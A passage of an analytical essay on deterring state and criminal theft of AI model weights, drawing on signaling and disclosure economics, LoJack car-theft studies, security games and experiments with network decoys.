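The data center is limited evidence that a lab's defenses work. Fearon's leaders are trying to prove that they care enough to fight, and spending is good evidence of that. A lab has to prove that its defenses work, and a badly designed data center can cost as much as a good one. The spending shows that the lab made an effort, or wanted to look as if it did. This is still some evidence, because a lab that spends nothing on security is almost certainly soft. Suppose that 90% of hard labs and 40% of soft labs spend heavily. Then about 49% of the big spenders are hard, and the attacker, whose estimate for a big spender is 21%, still attacks.

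The promise to pay seems better because its cost depends on how good the security is. Against one serious attempt, a hard lab expects to pay 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, while a soft lab expects to pay $200 million. If looking strong is worth $50 million to each lab, only the hard lab should make the promise. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes a similar argument about cars. Buyers can't easily check how well a car is made, but anyone can see when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can substitute for proof of quality.

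Theft of data is harder to see than a breakdown, so a lab may never learn that it owes its customers anything. Even if the lab detected every theft, the promise would have another flaw. Attackers who believe it stay away, so a poorly secured lab can make the same promise and never have to pay. Poorly secured labs will therefore copy the promise until attackers stop believing it. A leader with tied hands can still choose to fight when challenged, but a poorly secured lab can't choose to be secure when the thieves arrive.

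A lab could get around this by inviting attacks. Suppose it offers $10 million to the first team that steals a dummy file from a replica of its secure network, and twenty teams try, each with the same independent chance of success as the state attacker. A hard lab has an 18% chance of paying, for an expected cost of $1.8 million, while a soft lab is almost certain to lose the full $10 million. Only the hard lab would gain from making the offer if looking strong is worth more than $1.8 million but less than about $10 million. But the contest would give twenty teams a close look at the defenses, and an intelligence service that found a flaw might save it for the real network instead of claiming the prize. The teams would probably also be less capable than a top intelligence service, so surviving the contest would be weaker evidence of security than these figures imply.

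Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of signal, shown here with examples of how a lab might use them.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later events? | Possible example for a lab |
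|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building an isolated data center |
| Installment | Later | No | Paying guards and a large security team every year |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of it | A deposit that the lab gets back by passing surprise tests |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A payment to customers after a theft |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did when they were low. That favors something like the deposit, although Quek studied whether people would carry out threats and promises, not whether a defense works. Installment costs have a further weakness, since the sender may stop paying. For example, a lab can announce a large security team and quietly shrink it two years later.

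### What would happen if proof were free

Costly signals would be unnecessary if labs could prove how strong their security was. Grossman illustrated what would happen with a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

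Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer, and called the customer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Economists now call the process unraveling, because silence becomes less attractive as sellers with better products disclose their facts.

Suppose four labs have defenses that an attacker would beat 1%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. If none of them offers proof, the attacker assumes the average, about 18%. The 1% lab then proves its strength, which raises the average for the other three to 23%. That gives the 10% lab a reason to prove its strength too, and when it does, the average for the last two rises to 30%. The 20% lab then does the same, so the attacker knows that the one lab without proof is the weakest.

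This assumes that each lab benefits from looking a little stronger, as it would if the attacker had time to attack only one lab and chose the weakest. If the attacker is willing to attack every lab where its chance of success exceeds 3%, only the 1% lab gains by offering proof. The other three have no reason to offer it, but the attacker can still infer from their silence that they are weak.

Unraveling also depends on buyers being able to check what sellers tell them. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A lab's claim to have "world-class security" is vague in the same way. Milgrom also assumed that buyers could tell when sellers were withholding information.

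Milgrom also considered a customer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, so the customer should assume that everything else is no better than the worst fact shown. This is a serious problem for a lab that publishes a list of its best security measures, because a thief needs only one way in. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights. If a lab describes excellent protection against ten of them, an attacker learns little about the other 28.

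### Why silence doesn't prove weakness

In practice many sellers keep quiet. One of economists' two standard explanations, Robert Verrecchia's, is that disclosure is costly. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes his result that the higher the cost, the better a company's news must be for the company to disclose it.

In Grossman's apple example, suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and proving the number costs the seller as much as 10 apples are worth. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave their boxes unlabeled, so an unlabeled box is no longer certain to be empty. Buyers assume it holds 10 apples on average, so a seller with exactly 20 earns the value of 10 apples with or without proof. If proof costs as much as 20 apples, the cutoff rises to 40.

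A lab loses some security when it proves that its defenses are strong. Suppose a hard lab demonstrates its defenses in enough detail to convince the attacker completely, but the demonstration also raises the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 4%. The attacker's expected gain is now 40 against costs of 30, so it attacks. This lab can raise the attacker's chance by at most two percentage points without making an attack worthwhile, and a lab that starts at 2.5% can raise it by only half a point. The loss is greatest for defenses that depend on surprise, like Swire's hidden pit.

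Revealing details weakens some defenses more than others. In *Signalling Cyber Deterrence Through D3FEND*, Halunen and Keinonen judged how much a defender could safely reveal about each defensive technique in a catalogue maintained by the American research organization MITRE. They rated techniques for hardening systems, such as verifying users' identities, as the safest to reveal, and many of these would still work if an attacker knew the details. They rated detection tools as less safe to reveal, and decoys as among the least safe. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, which they didn't test in experiments.

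The measures that are safest to reveal are often ones that soft labs also have. Almost any company can verify identities and encrypt its traffic, so these measures hardly distinguish a hard lab from a soft one. A strict cap on how fast data can leave the network would be a better signal, because a soft lab that really installed one would become harder to steal from. But outsiders would need a way to confirm that the cap exists, perhaps through an auditor.

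The other explanation is that outsiders don't know whether a silent party has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the business. If investors know that some managers are uninformed, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed. Suppose half of the apple sellers don't know how many apples they have, and proof is free again. Sellers who know their count stay silent if they have 41 or fewer, and buyers value an unlabeled box at about 41 apples.

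A lab may well not know how strong its security is. It can't easily test its defenses against a full-scale attack by a foreign intelligence service, and even the specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about how much protection the same measures would give. A lab's knowledge also goes out of date as staff, software and attackers change. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models parties whose information differs only in its age. Those with fresh information pay to certify it, while those with old information stay silent. A lab that last tested its defenses two years ago has a similar reason to keep quiet.

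*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these explanations by treating ignorance as an infinitely high cost of disclosure, and shows that costs don't always prevent full disclosure. If the worst cases are common and extreme enough, anyone who stays silent risks being mistaken for one of them, so even parties with bad news may disclose it despite the cost, to prove that it isn't that bad. A few disastrous thefts from secretive labs could put other labs under the same pressure to disclose.

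Sellers may also stay silent for strategic reasons, and *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) collects several from earlier research. Sellers may avoid testing their products so that nobody can demand the results. They may withhold good news because sharing it would make their silence harder to explain when the news is bad. For example, a lab that published its test results every year would find it harder to explain skipping one. Sellers with the best products may say nothing to set themselves apart from mediocre ones that are eager to advertise.

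Jin and colleagues then tested whether unraveling happens when none of these reasons apply. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully, at no cost, or say nothing. A guesser then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the guesser earned more for an accurate one. In theory, guessers should treat silence as a 1. Most guessers consistently guessed higher, so senders with low numbers could profit from saying nothing. Guessers did better when they learned the true number after each round, or when the researchers told them how often senders with each number had reported it.

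Intelligence analysts may be more suspicious than these players were. But they rarely learn how strong a silent lab really was, so they may not get the feedback that helped the players improve.

### Bluffing and what limits it

Soft labs have a strong incentive to bluff. A soft lab that an attacker mistakes for a hard one avoids an attack that would have a 40% chance of success, and the bluff costs little more than a press release. Bluffing hurts hard labs because attackers who expect it also discount true claims.

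A breach can reveal that a lab was bluffing about its security. Suppose an attacker is 95% sure that a lab is hard to breach, then learns that someone has stolen the lab's weights. The attacker should now be only about 32% sure, and its estimate of its own chance of success should rise from 3% to 27%. A bluffing lab would therefore lose much of its credibility after a breach, but so would a lab that really was hard to breach and was unlucky.

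A successful bluff, though, prevents the attack that would expose it. In Spence's job market, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them and correct their mistakes. Spence noted that employers can't do this for applicants who never enter their market, because they get no data about them. Attackers likewise get no data from labs they leave alone. Even when a theft happens, the lab may not notice it, and the thief has no reason to announce it.

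An attacker that doubts a lab's security can keep trying and learn from its failures. Suppose it starts out 30% sure that the lab is hard to breach, and each attempt is independent. It then needs eight failures in a row before its estimated chance of success drops below 3%. A lab that is hard to breach still has about an 8% chance of losing its weights during those eight attempts, so proving its strength this way is risky. The attacker might also blame its failures on its own tools and try again with better ones.

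Reputation may discourage bluffing even when exposure is unlikely. Trager cites Sartori's argument that states' threats are more credible because states need to protect their reputations for future bargaining. A lab that expects to make security claims for many years has a similar reason to be honest, though a weaker one if nobody checks those claims.

Legal liability penalizes false statements, but it mostly deters specific ones. A court can test whether a lab keeps its weights on an isolated network, but not whether it "takes security extremely seriously." Fear of lawsuits may therefore lead labs that exaggerate their security to make vaguer claims instead of honest ones. It may also make labs with strong security more cautious about giving details.

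The attacker can also check a lab's claims by scanning its public systems, reading its job advertisements or recruiting an employee. Such spying is better at exposing weak security than at confirming strong security. If an employee reports that the weights sit on an ordinary server, the attacker knows the lab's claim is false. But an employee who reports strict controls may not know about every way around them, or about every hidden alarm.

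Spying may not be worth much to the attacker anyway. Attacking a hard lab costs it 30 for an expected gain of 10, so finding out in advance that a lab is hard saves it 20. If only 30% of labs are hard, checking a lab first is worth an average of 6, less than a third of the operation's direct cost of 20, so the attacker has little reason to check before attacking. If 90% of labs were hard, checking would be worth 18, and the attacker would have much more reason to find out which claims were true.

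## Can a defense deter if nobody can see it?

A hidden defense can deter attackers who know that it exists but can't tell which targets have it. The best evidence comes from car theft. LoJack is a radio transmitter, about the size of a deck of cards, that installers hide in one of many possible places inside a car. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it is there. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch on the transmitter remotely and follow its signal to the car.

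A thief can't avoid cars with LoJack, because they look like all the others. If the risk of picking one deters thieves, every car in the area becomes safer, including those without the device. Economists call this general deterrence.

### LoJack in American cities

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated how much LoJack reduced car theft in the United States. LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986, in South Florida in 1988 and in three more markets in 1990, and by December 1994 it served 12 markets. This staggered rollout made its effect easier to separate from a national trend in car theft, which would have appeared everywhere at about the same time instead of following LoJack's arrival in each market.

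The NBER, an American economic research organization, summarized the study in *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). The summary reports that car theft rates had fallen by 50% in Boston since LoJack's introduction, by 35% in Newark, and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other causes may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt estimated that LoJack itself prevented about one theft a year for every three devices installed in a central city. The decline was smaller outside the central cities. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so car thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary.

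Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) writes in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* that Ayres and Levitt's estimates imply that putting LoJack, a hidden tracking device, in just 2% of cars reduced thefts by 60%.

Ayres and Levitt calculated that in high-crime areas, one more LoJack brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost, but the buyer received less than 10% of them. LoJack helped its buyer mainly after a theft, since police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack and only about 60% of stolen cars overall. It didn't make the buyer's car less likely to be targeted than the car next to it. Everyone else in the city benefited from the fall in theft without paying, so too few people bought the device. AI companies could have the same problem if one company's hidden alarms made spies more wary of every company, because its rivals would get much of the benefit for free.

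Deterrence may not explain the whole fall, because LoJack also helped police catch thieves. A thief in prison can't steal cars, whatever other thieves believe about LoJack. Thieves who took a car with LoJack were three times as likely to be arrested, and in Los Angeles the device led police to 53 "chop shops", which take stolen cars apart and sell the pieces.

### Mexico, where thieves knew which cars to avoid

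Gonzalez-Navarro studied a case in Mexico where thieves could tell which cars had LoJack. The device's distributor there made an exclusive deal with Ford, which installed LoJack at no extra charge in every new car of certain models sold in four states. The program began with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001 and grew to nine models. Ford's dealers advertised it heavily in local media. Thieves still couldn't find the transmitter inside a car, but they knew which models had one.

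Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from about 247 a year to 128. The records count a car as stolen even if the police recover it, so the fall means thieves took fewer of these cars. Thefts of other models in the same states didn't clearly change. If the police had arrested many of the thieves, thefts of those models should have dropped too. The Mexican figures are therefore better evidence than the American ones that LoJack worked by deterring thieves.

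Some thefts moved elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same Ford models rose by 52%, and in the nearest of those states they rose by 156%. That came to about 22 extra thefts a year, or 18% of the 119 that the program prevented. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to a market for parts from particular models, which led thieves to keep stealing those models where it was safer.

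The true displacement may have been larger than 18%. Thieves in the four LoJack states stole almost 3,900 cars of other models a year, so a hundred extra thefts among them would be hard to detect. Thefts of those models fell by an estimated 298, with a margin of error of about 460 either way, so the estimate is consistent with a rise large enough to cancel the program's whole benefit. In an earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) concluded that displacement had canceled nearly all of the benefit, using a different statistical method and somewhat different data.

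After a car's first year, the Mexican program resembled the American one in that thieves couldn't tell which cars had the tracking service. Ford paid for only the first year, and about 60% of owners renewed. Thefts were 51% lower than expected in a car's first year and still 44% lower in its second. Perhaps thieves didn't know that some owners had let the service lapse, or perhaps a 60% chance that a car was tracked worried them almost as much as a certainty.

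In both countries the public knew that LoJack existed, as deterrence requires. American thieves didn't know which cars had it, so it protected cars without it too, while Mexican thieves knew enough to look for the same Fords in other states. An AI company could copy the American arrangement by announcing that some of its servers have hidden alarms without saying which. If it instead announced which systems were well protected, a spy who wanted a particular model might, like the Mexican thieves, look elsewhere for another copy of its weights, for instance at a cloud provider.

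### How many targets need the hidden defense?

LoJack worked at 2% coverage because a thief who picked the wrong car had a lot to lose. Suppose that a share s of targets have a hidden defense that always works. An attacker gains G by hitting an unprotected target and loses L by hitting a protected one. Attacking a random target pays if

(1 − s) × G > s × L

so the attacker is better off staying away once s exceeds G / (G + L).

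A car thief who gains 5,000 from a success and loses 100,000 from an arrest should stop when about 5% of cars are protected. States usually suffer little when caught. A state attacker that gains 1,000 from stolen weights and loses only 10 if it fails should continue until more than 99% of targets are protected. The table adds other invented cases.

| Attacker | Gain from a success | Loss from a failure | Share of targets that must be protected |
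|---|---|---|---|
| Chop shop that could lose its whole business | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Car thief who always goes to prison after taking a protected car | 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% |
| Car thief who goes to prison one time in five | 5,000 | 20,000 on average | 20% |
| State that would lose as much as it hoped to gain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| State that loses little | 1,000 | 10 | 99.0% |

Chop shops may help explain why such low coverage had such a large effect. A thief with these gains and losses would still find it worthwhile to steal cars when only 2% had LoJack. But a single tracked car could lead the police to a chop shop and put its owner out of business, so the owner had reason to stop buying stolen cars even when coverage was too low to deter a thief. Thieves would then have had fewer buyers.

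The state's threshold is higher than the 95% in the earlier example of hard and soft labs, because in that example even the soft labs stopped most attacks and each attempt cost the attacker more than it costs the state.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker who hits a protected target gets nothing. That is roughly true of cars, because LoJack lets the police recover the car, but not of copied weights. If a hidden alarm identifies the spies only after the file has left the building, the state gains 1,000 and loses 10, so the alarm wouldn't deter it even if every lab had one. To deter theft of weights, a hidden alarm has to go off early enough for someone to stop the copying.

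### When should a defender announce, hide or randomize?

Unlike car owners, who each decided whether to buy LoJack, a single defender with a limited number of guards has to choose where to put them and how much to tell the attacker. Game theorists have reached different answers, depending mainly on what they assume the attacker already knows.

If the attacker knows a lot about the defender, the defender usually does better by disclosing its defenses. Bier (2023) summarizes a model, developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, in which the defender prefers its allocation of defenses to be public rather than secret. An attacker who can see where the defenses are will avoid them, so a public allocation lets the defender steer attacks away from what it values most.

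Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, considered whether a defender should reveal its true allocation, a false one or nothing. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, extended this work to repeated attacks. They explain that honest disclosure is best if the attacker already knows the defender's "type" (facts such as the value of what it protects, its costs and how well its defenses work) and honesty costs no more than secrecy. When the attacker doesn't know the type, some defenders do better by hiding their allocation or lying about it, because they can pass for a defender that is less attractive to attack.

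AI companies are in the second situation, since outsiders don't know how well their defenses work. But the repeated model also shows how an attacker can learn what a defender is hiding. In each period the attacker decides whether to attack, and an attack succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e), where e is the strength of the defense. A defense of strength 1 stops half of all attacks, and one of strength 3 stops three quarters. The attacker learns from each result. If it can also find out what the defender did in the previous period, secrecy lasts only one period, because the attacker can compare the defender's claims with what it actually did. Zhuang and colleagues solved this model only for numerical examples with one attacker and two possible types of defender. These examples prove that secrecy is sometimes the better choice, but not how often.

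A defender may also have to leave a weakness unfixed to keep it hidden. In a 2007 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, which Zhuang and colleagues summarize, the defender knows which of its targets are vulnerable and the attacker doesn't. Reinforcing the weak targets would reveal them, so the defender allocates its money as if it didn't know which they were. An AI company that suddenly put extra guards on one data center would likewise risk revealing that the center was vulnerable.

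A third option is to announce a random plan. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to probabilities, such as patrolling one building on half of all nights and another on the rest. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching over a long period but doesn't know where the patrol will be tonight. The American version of LoJack is similar in that the odds are public but the location is secret.

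*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, by Guo, An and colleagues, compares this kind of openness with hiding some of the guards. In their example, a police station protects three districts. A successful attack is worth 12 to the attacker in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the police lose the same amount. Neither side gains or loses anything from an attack on a patrolled district. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half.

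With one patrol, the police split their time between A and B, and the attacker expects to gain 6. With two patrols and an announced plan, they cover A and B seven eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 1.5 wherever it strikes. If the police instead always show one patrol and put any second patrol in plain clothes, the attacker can't tell a weak day from a strong one. It attacks A or B, where it expects to gain 3. On strong days the police cover both districts completely and lose nothing, instead of the 1.5 they would lose by announcing their plan.

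Guo and colleagues prove that hiding guards is at least as good as announcing them whenever one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In other cases, announcing can be better. For example, if catching an attacker in district C were worth 8 to the police, they would want to draw attacks there, and a public plan would let them do so.

The attacker in this example has to strike somewhere, so the model can't show whether it would have been deterred. Suppose instead that it can stay home, and that it attacks only if it expects to gain more than 2. On strong days, an announced plan deters it, because it expects to gain only 1.5. Hidden patrols don't, because it expects to gain 3, so it attacks and fails. The police lose nothing either way if their two patrols never make a mistake, but a defender whose defenses sometimes fail would rather deter the attack.

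The example also assumes that the attacker believes what it sees. The police can hide a patrol but can't display one they don't have, whereas an AI company can easily claim to have alarms it never installed. A foreign intelligence service also can't learn a company's plan by watching, as it might learn a police patrol schedule. Guo and colleagues doubt that attackers observe even ordinary patrols as well as the Stackelberg model assumes.

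### Decoys in computer networks

Decoys are the closest equivalent in a computer network to LoJack, the hidden car tracker, because an intruder may know that they exist without knowing where they are. A company can plant fake files, and it can also set up fake machines that raise an alarm when anyone connects to them.

An intruder usually has to explore many machines, so even a few decoys are dangerous. If 5% of the machines are decoys and the intruder picks 50 at random, the chance of touching at least one is 92%. That would deter the car thief, but not the state in the earlier example, which requires 99%. The intruder would have to touch about 90 machines to reach that risk.

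*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022), by US National Security Agency researcher Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, describes a pilot study of decoys. Three experienced professional testers attacked a working research network four times, roughly six months apart.

| What the team knew | Were there decoys? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about decoys | Yes | The team aimed 83% of its attacks at decoys, which were 19% of the machines |
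| That the network had decoys | Yes | It grew more cautious but still couldn't identify them |
| That the network had decoys, which was false | No | It spent a lot of time hunting for them and confidently labeled real machines as fake |
| How the decoys worked, from the user guide | Yes | It avoided detection, but only by using slower, older methods |

Revealing that the decoys existed did little to weaken the defense, but revealing how they worked let the attacking team get past the alarms. However, the pilot had only three participants and no comparison group, and the team may have learned from one round to the next.

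The main experiment, the Tularosa study, was much larger, with 139 "red teamers", professionals whom organizations hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed the results for 123 of them. Each tester worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. The researchers randomly assigned testers to four groups, which differed in whether the network also had 50 decoys and whether the testers read a warning that "There may be deception on the network." One measure was how often testers tried a well-known Windows attack called EternalBlue on real machines, as counted by intrusion-detection software.

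| Group | Testers | Average EternalBlue alerts on real machines |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 |

Decoys worked best when testers knew they might be there. In the group with neither decoys nor a warning, 53% of testers tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% in the group with both. Warned testers touched their first decoy sooner, after about 12 minutes compared with 21 for unwarned testers, apparently because some went looking for the deception. But only half as many warned testers as unwarned ones went on to try logging in to a decoy.

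Decoys were also good at detecting intruders. Every tester who faced them set off a decoy alarm before breaking into a real machine. More than half of the commands that named a particular machine's address targeted decoys. There was evidence that 13 testers copied valuable files from the network without decoys, compared with 6 from the network with them, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

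Warning testers about deception when there were no decoys did much less. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, even though some of those testers blamed their failures on deception. The pilot had suggested that a bluff could work. The researchers suspect that their simulated network lacked the odd faults that a nervous intruder might mistake for a trap. So far, a company without decoys has little reason to expect that pretending to have them will help much.

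Organizations might deter more attackers by truthfully announcing that they use deception, but few do. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and cyber deception tactics*, an article on trials by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that only 10% of organizations publicly say they use it.

The Tularosa study tested whether decoys hinder an intruder, not whether they deter one. The testers started inside the network, and attacking it was their job, so they couldn't decide the attack wasn't worth the trouble. Their end-of-day reports give some idea of what they believed. Testers who faced decoys without a warning were more likely to call the network secure than testers who had neither decoys nor a warning. Testers who had both made the least progress, yet only 24% of them reported mostly failures, slightly fewer than in the group with neither. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the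 warning gave these testers an excuse. A spy agency with a similar excuse might not conclude its chances were poor, and might try again.

Some of the results may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups on many measures and, for lack of space, reported only the statistically significant comparisons.

Paid testers are imperfect stand-ins for spies. The testers all worked in the United States. Nobody was defending the network, and nobody would punish them for being noticed, so they had less reason to be careful. They had one day, while more than half said their usual jobs lasted a week or longer, and over 70% normally worked in teams. Only one tester correctly identified any of the decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes. An intelligence service with months to work might do better, though the decoys in the experiment were simple and a company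 could buy more convincing ones.

A state could buy the same decoys. It could then study how they behave and read the manual, as the pilot team did before its fourth attack, so that attack may be a better indication of how spies would act than the main experiment. A company that announces its decoys would therefore do well to withhold the supplier's name or change the decoys enough that the manual no longer describes them.

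## Why are states harder to deter than other thieves?

Car theft fell sharply in American cities where only a small share of cars carried a hidden tracker. An intelligence service that wants an AI model's weights is much harder to deter than a car thief, and every term of the decision rule contributes to the difference. Under that rule, an attacker tries whenever its estimated chance of success, p, is above (C + q × L) / V, where C is the cost of trying, q × L is the expected penalty and V is the value of the prize.

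Suppose a criminal gang and a state each need an expected gain of at least 30 to justify stealing a model's weights, which are worth 50 to the gang and 1,000 to the state. The gang needs a 60% chance of success, and the state needs only 3%. The state can also use the model itself, whereas the gang would have to find a buyer or demand a ransom, and either could lead the police to it.

This gang won't attack a lab if its chance of success is only 40%. Cutting that chance to 5% will stop many more of the state's attacks, but the state will still attack and the gang will still stay away. A lab also can't infer from a lack of criminal attacks that states are staying away.

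### Cheaper attempts and smaller penalties

The same attack can cost a state less than it costs a gang. A gang has to pay its hackers or promise them a share, while a state's hackers draw salaries whether or not they attack a particular lab. If salaries make up 15 of the 20 that an operation costs, the attack adds only 5 to what the state would spend anyway. The saving is smaller if the team is busy, because it has to give up another target. But *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) cites an observation by US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, that attacks persist because opportunity costs are low and because tools and points of entry can stay useful for a long time.

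States also have less to fear from being caught. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of punishment. A burglar whom the police catch may go to prison, but a government hacker whom investigators identify usually stays at home, beyond the reach of foreign police, and can keep working even if other governments respond with indictments or sanctions.

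Governments also tolerate a lot of spying. Miller and Pollard (2019), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, describe an apparent understanding among states that hacking to gain intelligence, or even to prepare for a possible future attack, doesn't warrant an escalatory response. They class the theft of intellectual property as a hostile act. Stealing model weights fits both descriptions, because weights are a company's property and also a strategic technology that any rival government would want to examine. Treating the theft as hostile may still not deter a state much. Miller and Pollard note that Chinese theft of intellectual property continued years after President Xi Jinping agreed to stop it.

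The table shows how these advantages add up. It starts with the state from the earlier example and makes three cumulative changes. The figures are invented, and the prize is worth 1,000 throughout.

| The state's situation | C | q | L | C + q × L | Attacks if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 20 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 3% |
| It pays the team's salaries anyway | 5 | 10% | 100 | 15 | 1.5% |
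| Victims are also less likely to identify it | 5 | 5% | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Other governments also treat the theft as ordinary spying | 5 | 5% | 20 | 6 | 0.6% |

A hard lab, against which this state's attacks would succeed 1% of the time, deters it in the first two cases and barely deters it in the third. In the last case, the state attacks even though it knows exactly how strong the lab is, so better proof of that strength wouldn't help. The lab would have to be even harder to break into, or the state would need to have more to lose from attempting the theft.

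### Hiding behind other attackers

The chance of being caught depends on whether the victim notices the theft and blames the right state. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers and one defender who wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. The defender can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker or respond to an attack that never happened.

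Some mistakes about who was behind an attack have been serious. In 1998, hackers took sensitive data from American military networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

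In the model, one attacker's aggression protects the others from retaliation. Suppose a lab discovers a theft but finds no clue to the culprit, and only two states ever attack labs. If each makes five attempts a year, each has a 50% chance of being guilty. If the first state increases its attempts to fifteen, the chance that the second is guilty falls to 25%. The victim's government becomes less willing to retaliate against the second state, which then has more reason to attack. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, Baliga says that if Americans expect attacks from Russia, China or even France can hack them and "we would think it's likely Russia".

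Attackers can also plant false clues. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a convenient choice because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures.

Better detective work usually makes it harder for attackers to hide, but Baliga and colleagues found that it doesn't always strengthen deterrence. Defenders strengthen deterrence when they reduce false alarms, or when they detect more attacks without making the culprits harder to identify. They can weaken it when they detect more attacks whose source is unclear, or when they seek too much certainty. For example, a government that gets used to conclusive proof may stop acting on evidence it once thought good enough.

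Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at identifying attackers and, contrary to conventional wisdom, have traced much of the significant activity. Accused states can still create confusion about who was responsible. After China was blamed for the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign, a Chinese agency blamed the United States instead, a claim that RUSI, a British defense research institute, calls almost certainly false.

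Theft gives investigators fewer clues than coercion does. A state that hacks another to force a concession has to reveal what it wants, which narrows the list of suspects, whereas copying model weights involves no demands.

### Why failure doesn't stop a state

A state can absorb many failures, while a criminal who fails may go to prison, run out of money or switch to an easier target. Political scientist Richard Harknett said in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017) that a cyber defender defends "only in the moment". Stopping an attack has little effect on the adversary's ability to launch the next one.

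Suppose each attempt on a lab has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

To keep that risk down to 10%, the lab would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.2%.

Repeated attempts are worthwhile only if their expected total cost is less than the value of the prize. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a state needs 50 attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs 30, including the expected penalty, the state will spend an average of 1,500 on a prize worth 1,000, so it shouldn't start. If it already pays its team's salaries and each attempt costs only 15, it will spend an average of 750 and should keep trying until it succeeds.

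The attempts can also come from several states. Five intelligence services making ten attempts each expose the lab to the same 64% risk, and deterring one of them reduces that risk only to 55%.

The assumption that attempts are independent may be too pessimistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the state's methods either can't work against this lab at all or work 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but 50 attempts now have only a 44% chance of success, because trying again is useless if the methods can't work. Learning from failures has the opposite effect. If, starting from 2%, each failure raised the state's chance on the next attempt by a tenth of its previous value, 19 attempts would give it a 65% chance of stealing the weights.

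### What attackers learn without an announcement

An attacker can discover a lab's unannounced defenses by running into them. If a stolen password stops working an hour after its first use, someone has probably noticed. If a large transfer fails and a small one goes through, the lab probably limits transfer size. This knowledge helps the attacker plan, but it may also convince them that the lab is well defended.

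As an invented example, suppose a theft takes four steps, and the attacker at first overestimates its chances at each one.

| Step | Attacker's first estimate | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 80% | 50% |
| Reach the research systems | 70% | 30% |
| Reach the weights | 60% | 20% |
| Copy them out before anyone intervenes | 60% | 33% |
| All four | 20% | 1% |

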